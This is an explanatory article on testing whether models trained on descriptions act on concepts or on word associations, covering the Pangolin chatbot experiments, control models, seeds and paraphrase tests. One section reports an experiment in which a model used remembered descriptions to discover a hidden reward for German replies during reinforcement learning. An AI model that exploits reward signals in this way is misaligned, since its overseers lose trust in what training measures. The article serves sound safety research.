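# Testing whether a language model trained on descriptions acts on a concept or on word associations

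## Behavior learned from descriptions

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers usually teach a model a behavior by giving it examples. To get a chatbot that answers in German, they train the model on many questions with German answers. But they can also train it on statements that the chatbot answers in German, with no German answers in the text, and sometimes the model then starts answering in German. Training a model on statements that describe a fact or behavior, with no examples of the behavior, is called declarative training.

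When a model trained on descriptions of a German-speaking chatbot replies in German, there are two possible explanations. Training may have given it something like the concept of that chatbot, which then shapes its output wherever the chatbot comes up. Or training may only have linked some words to others, so that the model replies in German only when a test happens to reuse the right words. The replies look the same in both cases, so telling the two explanations apart takes experiments designed for the purpose.

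### Tokens, finetuning, activations and log-odds

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Finetuning is further training after pretraining, the first round of training on web pages, books and code. It uses far fewer texts, which the researcher chooses. In both rounds, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that the model assigns higher probability to the training texts. Training can reinforce any pattern that helps the model predict the next token, whether or not learning that pattern amounts to understanding.

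A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for a given prompt (the text someone gives it), while its weights stay the same across prompts. The activations at one layer form a vector, or long list of numbers, and some directions in that vector space correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model to pick the safe option in made-up scenarios, though no option in the data was labeled as safe. They then extracted the direction that finetuning had added to the activations. The tokens this direction promoted most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, as well as "clarinet", for no evident reason. Researchers call a fixed vector like this a steering vector when they add it to a model's activations to push its behavior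 in one direction.

Log-odds compare two possible outputs. If a reply can begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", the log-odds of "Sure" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(p(Sure) / p(Sorry)). Zero means the two are equally likely. If these are the only two options, a rise of 1 takes "Sure" from 50% to about 73%, or from 1% to about 2.7%. At 2.7% the model still nearly always begins with "Sorry", so log-odds reveal a change that anyone who only read the replies would miss.

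### Descriptions and demonstrations

A description is a training statement about how something is or how a model behaves, while a demonstration is training text that shows the behavior itself. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, put both into one finetuning set so that they conflicted. Their demonstrations were short chats in which a user asks what to do about an infected ear and the assistant declines with a reply starting "Sorry". Their descriptions were sentences outside any chat, stating that the assistant should answer questions about a different body part, which no demonstration covered. The design measures how far a statement can shift a model away from the pattern in its examples.

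Synthetic document finetuning is declarative training on a much larger scale, in which researchers train a model on many generated documents written as if a chosen claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one language model write papers, news articles and textbooks set in a world where, for instance, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They finetuned another model on 40,000 of these documents, each with a tag at its head, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the finetuned model tended to bring up the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

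To act on a description it saw only in training, a model must use out-of-context reasoning. This means using information from training to reach a conclusion when neither the information nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt. Owain Evans, who worked on several of the early experiments, gives a simpler example in a 2026 primer. A model must say immediately, without writing out any reasoning, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year.

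Researchers presumably use invented facts because a model might have memorized the answer to a question about real ones. Evans (2026) concedes in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned or memorized. With an ordinary model, researchers can at best choose questions whose answers are unlikely to be stated in its training data. If they invent the facts, they write the relevant training text themselves and can check what is in it.

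### The Pangolin experiment

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and a single task. They finetuned models on descriptions of the chatbots, then tested whether the models could act as them.

| Chatbot | Task in its descriptions | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Answer in German | A language detector classes the reply as German |
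| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | ChatGPT, acting as grader, judges the answer false |
| Raccoon | Give the antonym of an adjective | The antonym, or a listed synonym of it, appears |
| Aardvark | Give a country's international calling code | The right number appears |
| Kakapo | Extract the name from the input | The reply opens with the name or has it in quotation marks |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment of the input | The right one of "positive" and "negative" appears, without the other |
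| Quokka | Reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to anything | The phrase appears |

Pangolin's descriptions are English sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". In most versions of the experiment, the finetuning set also includes many rewordings, some as loose as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Berglund and colleagues read the rewordings to make sure none contained an example of the task. Most versions also include three chatbots outside the seven, with both descriptions and demonstrations. These give the model evidence that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior. One of the three answers in French, so the training text may well show a chatbot replying in a foreign language, though it never shows Pangolin doing so.

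The usual test prompt is in English and never mentions German. It gives an input such as "What's the weather like?", followed by "Pangolin:", and the model continues from there. "Es ist sonnig" ("It is sunny") scores 1. An English reply scores 0, even if it is accurate or explains that Pangolin speaks German. Each chatbot gets 100 questions, and the overall score is the average across the seven chatbots. The researchers also read ten replies per task to check whether the models were writing out the description before acting on it, and found no case of this.

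The models were base versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1, meaning they had not been trained to follow instructions. Their pretraining data included plenty of German, so the experiment tests whether descriptions can attach an existing ability to a new name, not whether they can teach a model German.

### Three things a German reply could mean

A surface association is a learned link from particular words or formats in the training text to particular output words. Next-token training produces such links easily. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) point out in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that a model finetuned on "The capital of France is Paris" can predict "Paris" merely because it appears near "France" and "capital". A model that has learned only this co-occurrence will also predict "Paris" after "The capital city of France is not".

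The obvious surface association for Pangolin is from its name to the English word "German", because the two appear next to each other in the training text. A model that followed only this association would write "German" or recite a description, and both responses score zero. Word association could explain success on Quokka far more easily. Its descriptions can contain the target phrase word for word, so a model could pass by repeating a string it had stored next to the name. The seven tasks therefore provide evidence of different strength, which an average score hides.

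Word association could also explain success on Pangolin's task. Pretraining has already connected the word "German" with text written in German, so if finetuning connects Pangolin with German in any way, the model may answer in German. This would be a bare concept association, a link between two concepts that ignores how the description relates them, for example whether it affirms or denies the link. A model relying on such an association would answer in German as Pangolin even after training on "Pangolin never answers in German". It might do the same if Pangolin's only connection to the language were a job translating German into English.

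Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that language models readily link unrelated concepts. They finetuned five models on invented people, each with a country and a programming language, and paired every country with one language at random. The training text gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only the country for the rest. When asked which language the rest used, four of the five models ranked the paired language, on average, between first and third among ten candidates. These models would infer that a person codes in Java, for example, just because the training text had paired Java with that person's country.

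Huang and colleagues call this hallucination. That seems a little harsh, since the pairing held without exception in the training text and a statistician might also have expected it to continue. None of the training facts denied a link, so the experiment does not test whether a link like this would survive a denial. It does show that about four people per pairing were enough for models to connect two concepts.

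Concept-mediated behavior depends on an internal representation of a concept, so any input that evokes the concept produces the behavior, whatever the wording. In Pangolin's case, the model would represent this particular chatbot as one that replies in German. The name would evoke that representation, and so would a mention of the company that makes Pangolin, if the model had learned elsewhere which company that was. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that finetuning could produce such behavior easily because the base model already has representations of many general concepts and uses them for many purposes, so finetuning only needs to push the activations toward the right one. They tested this hypothesis on tasks such as risky choices and disguised city names, not on Pangolin.

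### Three marks of mediation

If a concept mediates the behavior, the behavior should follow the concept across wordings. It should also follow the content of the description, so that a different claim about Pangolin and German produces different conduct. And it should disappear when an experimenter removes the concept's representation from the model's activations. Suppose that a model answers in German as Pangolin. The three explanations then predict the following:

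| What the experimenter does | Surface association | Bare concept association | Concept-mediated behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to Pangolin in words that its descriptions never used | German stops | German continues | German continues |
| Trains instead on "Pangolin never answers in German" | German continues | German continues | German stops |
| Removes the representation of the concept | German continues | German stops | German stops |

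A model that has learned only an association between concepts also passes two of these tests, because it too relies on concepts. Only changing the content of the description can reveal this, so success across many rewordings is weaker evidence than it appears.

Removing everything a model has learned about German would stop the German replies whichever explanation is correct. The removal therefore has to be narrow, and a control has to confirm that the model can still write German when a user requests it.

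Real models may also partly match both columns. Zhang and colleagues found traces of both word co-occurrence and factual association in the same finetuned models, mostly in different layers. A model's behavior can therefore depend partly on co-occurrence, so it is useful to measure how much of the behavior persists under each test.

Slocum and colleagues use related criteria for whether a model believes an implanted fact. They check whether the model applies the fact in loosely related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements. The first criterion overlaps with following a concept across wordings. The second is separate, because a model can represent a claim and still drop it when someone argues back. The third shows that a representation exists, but removing that representation tests whether the behavior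 depends on it.

### Why the difference matters

Developers have begun to use descriptions to shape what models value. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a written statement of how the model should behave. The usual training on examples of good conduct comes afterward. Two models trained on identical examples can end up with different values if their documents discussed different Specs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that demonstrations of good conduct were often not enough. It also reported that training its model Claude on documents about Claude's constitution (the company's account of how Claude should act) improved the model's conduct in tests that looked nothing like the documents.

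A value taught through descriptions is only useful if the model applies it in situations that the writers did not foresee, and those situations will rarely repeat the documents' wording. If a model associates "be honest about mistakes" only with the words "honest" and "mistakes", it will not apply the value halfway through a programming job in which neither word comes up. Tests that use the documents' vocabulary would not reveal this problem.

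A model can fail, however, even when it has learned more than a shallow association. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model trained on documents about a set of values called the Charter followed it 90% of the time when its later finetuning examples were ambiguous. When 2% of those examples clearly supported a rival motive, the model favored that motive instead. This could happen if the model had learned only a word association, but also if it had learned the concept well and the new examples had a stronger effect on its behavior.

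## Shallow explanations and the comparison models that expose them

If a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin replies in German, a shallow explanation is easy to invent or dismiss afterward. Experimenters do better to write down the rival explanations, and what each one predicts, before training. There are at least six rival explanations in the Pangolin case.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts for Pangolin | Comparison that exposes it |
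|---|---|---|
| The base model would do it anyway | German replies before any finetuning | The untrained model |
| Examples leaked into the descriptions | Some "descriptions" contain German replies, which the model copies | Reading the descriptions |
| Shared words | Words that the test prompt shares with the training text trigger German | A model trained without Pangolin's descriptions (a partial check) |
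| Global shift | German replies whichever chatbot the prompt names | Prompts about other chatbots |
| Similarity between related words | Some German from an "Armadillo" chatbot, or some Dutch from Pangolin | None of these four |
| Bare concept association | German replies even if the descriptions deny that Pangolin speaks German | None of these four |

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one belief about oneself, for instance that one is incapable. They distinguished three explanations of what a model had learned by what each predicts. If the model had only learned associations between wordings, its answers to other kinds of question should change in no particular direction. If it had picked up a gloomy tone, all the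 negative beliefs should rise together. If it had acquired the belief, that belief should rise most. The training texts were demonstrations rather than descriptions, but similar rival explanations apply to models trained on descriptions.

All ten models expressed the trained belief more often, by 14 to 24 percentage points, on kinds of question absent from training. Tone explained part of this increase, but among answers with the same tone as the training text, 46% to 52% expressed the trained belief, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone. One of the six beliefs was an exception. Models trained on feeling unlovable shifted more toward expressing worthlessness than unlovability. Without written predictions, this result could easily have been counted as a success too.

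The fifth rival in the table, similarity, is less familiar than the others. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term "semantic leakage" for text that relates too closely to irrelevant words in the prompt. In the title's example, a model told that a person likes yellow says that the person drives a school bus. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested prompts that attach the concept to somebody else, so that a leak would be like making Ben a bus driver because Anna likes yellow. All nine models still leaked, and four of them leaked more when the names did not match. These experiments show that models can make such indiscriminate associations, but they leave open whether the Pangolin models did, because both put the stray concept in the prompt, whereas Pangolin's link to German comes from training.

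### The untrained model and the leak check

Before finetuning, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 2% across the seven chatbot tasks. Berglund and colleagues first finetuned it on a single sentence per chatbot, repeated 300 times, and it scored at most 6%. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. A small improvement over a baseline is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise in the baseline score.

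The score also needs to be broken down by task. When the training set included varied wordings and a few demonstrations for other chatbots, the same model scored 37% on the usual test prompt. But it scored about 100% as Quokka, which only has to repeat a stock phrase, and about 0% as Pangolin, which has to speak German. The difference between 37% and 2% therefore doesn't show that the model learned Pangolin's task.

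Even a clean baseline from the untrained model can mislead, because finetuning on almost anything changes a model. Wu and colleagues therefore trained comparison models on emotionally neutral replies to the same everyday events. These models chose answers expressing a sense of worth 14 to 24 points more often than before training, without being trained on that belief. Training on the belief added only another 5 to 17 points. If the researchers had compared their results only with the untrained model, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the belief.

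Checking for leaks means reading the descriptions, of which Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 per chatbot. For Pangolin, a leaked example would be a German reply, which software could find. Raccoon, which gives antonyms, requires more care because a playful description such as "Raccoon turns hot into cold" already contains a demonstration. Their procedure discarded any description that lacked certain required phrases, such as "German". This kept the descriptions accurate, but it also repeatedly placed the word alongside the chatbot's name, making it easy for a model to learn a link between the two words.

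Nobody can read millions of documents, so larger experiments need another safeguard. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, showing AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

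The synthetic documents covered scenarios much like those in 2,671 of the test questions, with thousands of documents per question. This overlap was deliberate and came close to leaking the test into the training data, so the researchers held out another 1,503 questions for which they wrote no documents.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, questions without |
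|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad behavior affected only the questions they matched, as expected if the model had learned something narrow about those scenarios. The documents about good behavior worked on both sets of questions. Copying from matching documents cannot explain the fall from 40% to 6%, but a general preference for pleasant-sounding answers could.

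### Experiment 3: a matched pair of models

A matched comparison model differs from the trained model only in whether its training included the descriptions under test. Berglund and colleagues built such a pair for their Experiment 3, which tested whether a model could use a description to find a hidden source of reward. The experiment also included a way to detect a small effect.

The treatment and control models both started as LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The treatment model's finetuning data contained 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, plus 50 demonstrations for each of two chatbots other than Pangolin. The control model's data left out the 300 descriptions of Pangolin but was otherwise the same, so the two training sets differed by 300 documents out of 3,100, or under 10%.

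Both versions then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from where it started. Every prompt asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a one-sentence film review. The score for a reply y was:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × is_german(y)

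Here sentiment(y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the review is positive, and is_german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. A very positive English review earns about 1 point, while even a very negative German one earns at least 10. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model writes, so a model that never tries German never receives the larger reward, and nothing in an English request for a film review suggests trying it.

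After 500 training steps, the treatment models replied in German 88% of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16, compared with 0.95 for the control models. The control models never found the reward for German and wrote increasingly positive reviews in English, much as the original LLaMA-7B did under the same training. German replies account for about 8.8 of the treatment models' 9.16 points. That leaves less than 0.4 for sentiment, so their reviews were considerably less positive than the control models'.

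This is strong evidence that the descriptions of Pangolin led to the German replies. The control models received the same prompts and rewards, and they had trained on the same descriptions of the other nine chatbots and the same demonstrations, including one chatbot's replies in French. They did not start replying in German, so the words the prompt shared with the rest of the training text were not enough to trigger that behavior.

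But this comparison does not show what the treatment models learned from the 300 descriptions. Removing the descriptions removed their mentions of the name "Pangolin" as well as their claims about it. A crude association between the name and German could have been enough, because the model only had to write German occasionally for the reward to reinforce it. After similar finetuning in the earlier experiment, LLaMA-7B answered in German as Pangolin 9% of the time. A stricter control would keep 300 documents that mention both Pangolin and German and change only their claims. It would also keep the two training sets the same size, as Tice and colleagues did by replacing the documents they filtered out.

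The important result is that the treatment models started replying in German at all, while the control models did not. The 88% does not measure how well the models learned from descriptions, because once German replies begin to earn rewards, the model is in effect training on its own German replies as demonstrations.

### German replies from the wrong chatbot

To check for a global shift, an experimenter asks the trained model to answer as other chatbots. During reinforcement learning, Berglund and colleagues did this with Barracuda, which speaks French, and Narwhal, which speaks Spanish in this experiment. The finetuning data included both descriptions and demonstrations of Barracuda, but only descriptions of Narwhal. All the rewarded prompts named Pangolin, but German became more common in the replies of all three chatbots.

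This counts against concept mediation at that stage. If the model's replies depended on what it had learned about each chatbot, it should answer in French as Barracuda. Its German replies contradict Barracuda's description, so they cannot come from that description. The more likely source is the reward, which has made German more probable whichever chatbot the prompt names. This presumably includes Pangolin, so a German reply from Pangolin no longer shows that the model is using Pangolin's description. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial for discovering the reward but that the model ignored them afterward.

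Their appendix supports a milder conclusion. German increased about a tenth as much for Barracuda as for Pangolin, and less still for Narwhal. Barracuda kept answering in French about 6% of the time. Narwhal's share of replies in Spanish rose from 0.01% to 0.15%, although no reward encouraged it. The researchers interpret this as a faint tendency to speak whatever language a chatbot's description calls for.

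So most of the new behavior stayed tied to the name Pangolin, though there was also a small global shift. But we would expect rewarding German on thousands of Pangolin prompts to tie the behavior to that name whether or not the model had learned a concept. The informative time to test other chatbots is therefore before reinforcement learning begins. That test matters even if training uses no rewards, because Wang and colleagues produced some out-of-context behaviors with a steering vector alone.

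### The description in the prompt as a ceiling

A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to learning from descriptions. For example, Aardvark is supposed to give a country's calling code, but the model may not have learned Zimbabwe's. To measure the best a model could do, experimenters put the description in the prompt, so the model does not have to recall it from training.

Berglund and colleagues gave the original models a few worked examples of following other instructions, then an instruction such as "Answer the question in German", then the question. The finetuned models, which had to rely on memory instead of an instruction in the prompt, scored consistently lower. The gap was wider for the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights than for the one with 6.7 billion. Part of the improvement with size therefore came from getting better at the tasks themselves, not at using remembered descriptions.

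The meaning of a score depends on the ceiling. A model that scores 20% when its ceiling is 25% has used its descriptions about as well as it could. If the ceiling were 90%, the same score would mean that the model mostly failed to retrieve or apply what it had read.

A high ceiling does not prove conceptual understanding, though. Wu and colleagues also stated a belief in the prompt, as a description of a persona. The models then favored answers expressing that belief, but the effect nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for how similar the answers were to the text. After training, the effect remained under the same control in nine of ten models. At least in that experiment, the description in the prompt seems to have had a shallower effect than training.

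### Recalling a description and acting on it

A model can recall Pangolin's description when asked what Pangolin does, or act on it when asked to answer a question about the weather as Pangolin. Experimenters should score these separately, because a link between words is enough for recall.

Berglund and colleagues measured recall with 50 prompts that had not appeared in training, counting an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords. Given enough descriptions, even the smallest GPT-3 model recalled them about as well as possible, but the smaller models improved much less at acting on them. If the researchers had tested only recall, they would have concluded that model size hardly mattered.

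Scoring recall and behavior separately also helps to diagnose a failure. A model that can neither recall a description nor act on it probably didn't learn it during finetuning. If the model can recall the description but replies to the weather question in English, it has learned the information but isn't applying it.

In the blog post *some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, a researcher repeated the chatbot experiment with a newer GPT-3 model and noticed that many answers named the task before performing it. For example, a reply might mention a "calling code" and then give the number. Once the model has recalled the words "calling code" from the description, it can produce the number from ordinary pretraining knowledge. When the researcher counted only answers that performed the task directly, accuracy fell from 34% to 17%.

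Berglund and colleagues found no recited descriptions, but they might have found some with more than ten replies per task or a stricter definition. However, in the blog post's experiment, adding examples of the desired answer format to the prompt returned the strict score to roughly its old level. The model may have been able to act on the descriptions all along without producing the format that the strict test required.

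### Why training runs count and test questions do not

One test of all seven chatbots yields 700 answers, but they all come from one model, so they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about declarative training. Another training run on the same data would give a different model. Changing the random seed, a number that sets such things as the order of the training texts, is enough to change the result.

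Suppose a researcher trains R models and asks each of them n fresh questions. The variance of the average score is then:

σ²(run) / R + σ²(question) / (R × n)

The first term comes from differences between training runs and the second from chance in the answers. More questions shrink only the second term. Suppose runs differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the model gets about half the questions right, so each answer has a standard deviation of about 50 points. One run with 100 questions then gives a standard error of about 7 points. Using 10,000 questions in that run lowers it only to 5, while five runs with 100 questions each lower it to about 3.

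Differences between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same finetuning, changing only the seed, and found that the spread between runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) accordingly treats the training run as the unit of replication, and counts later measurements of the same run as repeats. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a survey of 85 papers on language processing, more than half of which used seeds in risky ways. Twenty-four of them relied on a single fixed seed.

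Wu and colleagues report both kinds of interval. For one of their largest models, the trained belief rose by 23.1 points. The 95% interval is 18.6 to 27.4 if only the test questions vary, and 12.4 to 32.9 if the trained models vary too. Some of the extra width reflects differences among the six beliefs, because the researchers trained this model only once on each, but the wider interval is still the fairer one for a claim about training in general.

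Experiment 3 had 50 runs per condition, made up of five finetuning runs, each followed by ten rounds of reinforcement learning with different seeds. The descriptions entered during finetuning, so there were only five independent tests of them. Five can be enough to detect a large effect, because by chance alone, every one of five treatment models would outscore every one of five controls only once in 252 times.

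Tice and colleagues did not repeat their training runs because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Their error bars therefore show variation across eight wordings of the questions, not across training runs. Differences between runs seem unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9% after training on documents about good behavior, but the rise from 45% to 51% after documents about bad behavior is much less certain.

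### Links between concepts with no causal tie

The comparisons so far do not rule out bare concept association, which is also the rival explanation with the most developed theory. Huang and colleagues argue that models use the same mechanism to generalize correctly from new facts as they do when they hallucinate, and that this mechanism links concepts whether or not they are causally related.

The main experiment used five groups of 20 invented people. The members of each group shared two properties, such as being born in Brazil and programming in Assembly. The training text gave the second property for only four members of each group, and the model had to supply it for the other 16 in the test.

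The researchers tried five kinds of pairing. In one, people spoke the language of the city where they lived, so the second property followed from the first. Another paired the same cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three paired countries with programming languages, professions with disliked colors, and sports with music.

The score is the average rank of the right answer among ten candidates, counting from 0. The candidates are the five countries and the five programming languages. Random guessing among all ten would average 4.5, but a model might learn only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language. It would then average 2, so 2 is the better baseline.

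| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models were nearly perfect on the true pairing, presumably because they had already learned in pretraining which language people speak in Paris. On the pairings with no causal tie, 17 of 20 results beat the baseline of 2, a few of them narrowly. These figures are also close to best-case, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result.

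A repeat of the test with 500 real people paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. This time, the training text included both properties for half of the people. A model guessing among the ten sports would average 4.5, and the five models averaged between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama-3-8B averaged 2.29, with a standard error of 4.26, so its result is very weak evidence.

These results fit a single mechanism, but they do not prove that there is only one. For that, Huang and colleagues turn to a much simpler model that they can analyze mathematically. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, cut down to one layer with one attention head (the part that combines information from different tokens). If the head gives equal weight to the person s and the relation r, the score of a possible answer a is:

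score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and W(a, s) is the weight linking person s to answer a. In an ordinary transformer, W is the product of two matrices that training adjusts separately. Theorists often merge them into one for convenience, since both versions can compute the same functions. Huang and colleagues prove that training still leads the two versions to different solutions.

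Both versions settle on small weights that fit the training data, but they minimize different measures of size. The merged version minimizes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two-matrix version minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is low when the columns repeat the same few patterns.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Alice and Raul were both born in Brazil. The training text says that Alice codes in Assembly and nothing about what Raul codes in, so the weight x is free:

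| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | 1 |
| Assembly | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest when x = 0, so the merged version learns nothing about Raul's programming language. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 but falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so the two-matrix version makes Raul's column a copy of Alice's and predicts that Raul codes in Assembly.

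The general result concerns the margin, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Let m(train) be the number of people in each group with both properties in the training text, and m(test) the number with only the first. For a person whose second property is missing, the two-matrix version has a margin of at least:

min(√(m(train) / m(test)), 1)

With four people and sixteen, as in the main experiment, that gives 0.5. The margin is positive if even one person per group has both properties, which may be why large models needed so few examples. The merged version has a margin of zero between the right second property and any other, so it does no better than chance. When the researchers trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups, with one complete example per group, both fit the training data perfectly, but only the two-matrix version passed the test.

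The formula is the same whether or not the second property follows from the first. This is the central point in the argument that generalization and hallucination share a mechanism. The proof covers one simplified layer with fixed attention, and a large model may well have other ways to distinguish a sensible inference from a silly one. The table suggests that if the five large models have such ways, they often fail to use them.

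Controls on words cannot expose this rival explanation because it does not depend on shared words. The model can link "Brazil" and "Assembly" through people who have both properties, even if the two words never appear in the same sentence. The test prompt contains neither word.

A model that had only learned to associate Pangolin with German would pass every comparison in this section. The untrained model and the matched control, which is trained without the descriptions, would both reply in English because neither would have learned the association. The descriptions would contain no leaked examples. Other chatbots would behave normally because they would have no association with German. Exposing the association would require changing what the descriptions claim about Pangolin and German.

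## Paraphrase controls

Experimenters paraphrase descriptions in the training text to help a model learn them. They also word the test unlike anything in the training text, to find out whether the model depends on particular words. These two uses are easy to confuse, because a model that has learned from 300 wordings may seem not to depend on wording, even though each extra wording is another string it can match.

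A string matcher can pass a paraphrase test if it has stored enough phrasings of each fact. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a language model with an added memory that finds stored facts by matching short runs of tokens. The researchers stored each of four facts under one phrasing and asked about it in five other ways. The model answered half of the 20 questions, mainly those that ended in the same tokens as the stored phrasing. When the researchers stored each fact under all five test phrasings, the model answered every question.

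### Rewording the training text

In Experiment 1a, Berglund and colleagues trained models on 300 identical copies of each description, and accuracy reached at most 6%, against a 2% baseline. Experiment 1b replaced the copies with 300 different wordings, and accuracy rose to 17%. Adding 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots raised it to 37%. A model trained on the demonstrations and identical copies, without the rewordings, scored no higher than the baseline.

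The researchers also varied the proportion of rewordings while keeping the training set the same size. With no rewordings, accuracy was about 0%. When a tenth of the training texts were rewordings, or roughly 30 wordings per chatbot, accuracy was already clearly above the baseline.

Accuracy also rose with model size, but much of the rise came from Quokka, the chatbot that repeats a stock phrase. The last column below averages the published scores for the other six tasks. Those scores are rounded to the nearest 10%, so the averages are approximate.

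| GPT-3 model, smallest first | All seven chatbots | Quokka | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10% | 60% | 2% |
| Babbage | 14% | 80% | 2% |
| Curie | 29% | 90% | 18% |
| Davinci | 37% | 100% | 25% |

The two smallest models learned little except Quokka's phrase. Davinci also gave the right calling code 60% of the time and the right antonym 70% of the time, although no description contained those answers. These two results are better evidence of out-of-context reasoning than the overall average. The trend with model size is weaker in LLaMA-1. Excluding Quokka, the 7-billion-weight model scored about 13% and the 13-billion-weight model about 11%.

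All these scores come from a single prompt format that never appeared in training. Berglund and colleagues also tested davinci with other formats. It scored 42% with the format used in the demonstrations, between 29% and 37% with three unfamiliar formats in plain English, and 19% with one that looked like a Python session. Davinci therefore did not need a familiar format to succeed, though the Python one roughly halved its score. The 42% is hard to compare with the other scores because that format prompts the model to write out a thought such as "I must respond in German" before replying.

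The researchers meant to give the model a hint by adding to the prompt an example of another chatbot doing its job, but accuracy fell from 34% to 8% in one plain-English format and from 19% to 5% in the Python one. Perhaps the model imitated the example instead of recalling the description.

### Whether rewording builds a concept

Rewording the descriptions could help because it leads the model to form a concept of the chatbot, or because it supplies more pairs of words to associate. The Pangolin data do not distinguish between these explanations, because every rewording had to contain "German" and so repeated the same pair. Other experiments give some evidence for each.

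In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, finetuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the rest. Models that had seen one biography per person could recite it but rarely answer questions about it. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewriting the biographies in this experiment raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%.

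Allen-Zhu and Li then trained simple classifiers to extract each person's details from the models' activations. In models trained on varied text, the classifiers could find the details as soon as the model had processed the person's name. When the training text had only a single biography of each person, the details were spread across the other words of the text, so a question that gave only the name could not retrieve them.

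Shuffling the sentences of a biography also helped, although it added no new words. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy improved for the others as well. More word pairs cannot easily explain either result. The models seem to have learned a better way to store facts, but they stored each fact as a link from a name to an answer, and a surface association has that form too.

Zhang and colleagues found that rewording alone did not stop models from relying on co-occurrence. They finetuned models on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country, with ten phrasings of each. The models learned to prefer the right city over other cities, but they gave it almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is".

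A second version of the training text, which used indirect wording, worked much better. Each passage gave several cities a color and then stated only the color of the country's capital, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did. The next table gives results for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights. The last column is for questions that combine two facts, such as which animal a country's capital is famous for.

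| Training text | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two facts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten direct phrasings | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect wording | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

Anyone who had asked only the simple questions would have seen no difference between the two models.

Lee and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, that rewording helps by preventing overfitting. They trained models on 36 recent documents, including scientific papers and court opinions. Repeating a document word for word helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance on questions requiring inference collapsed. With nine paraphrases in rotation, performance kept improving for about 40 exposures.

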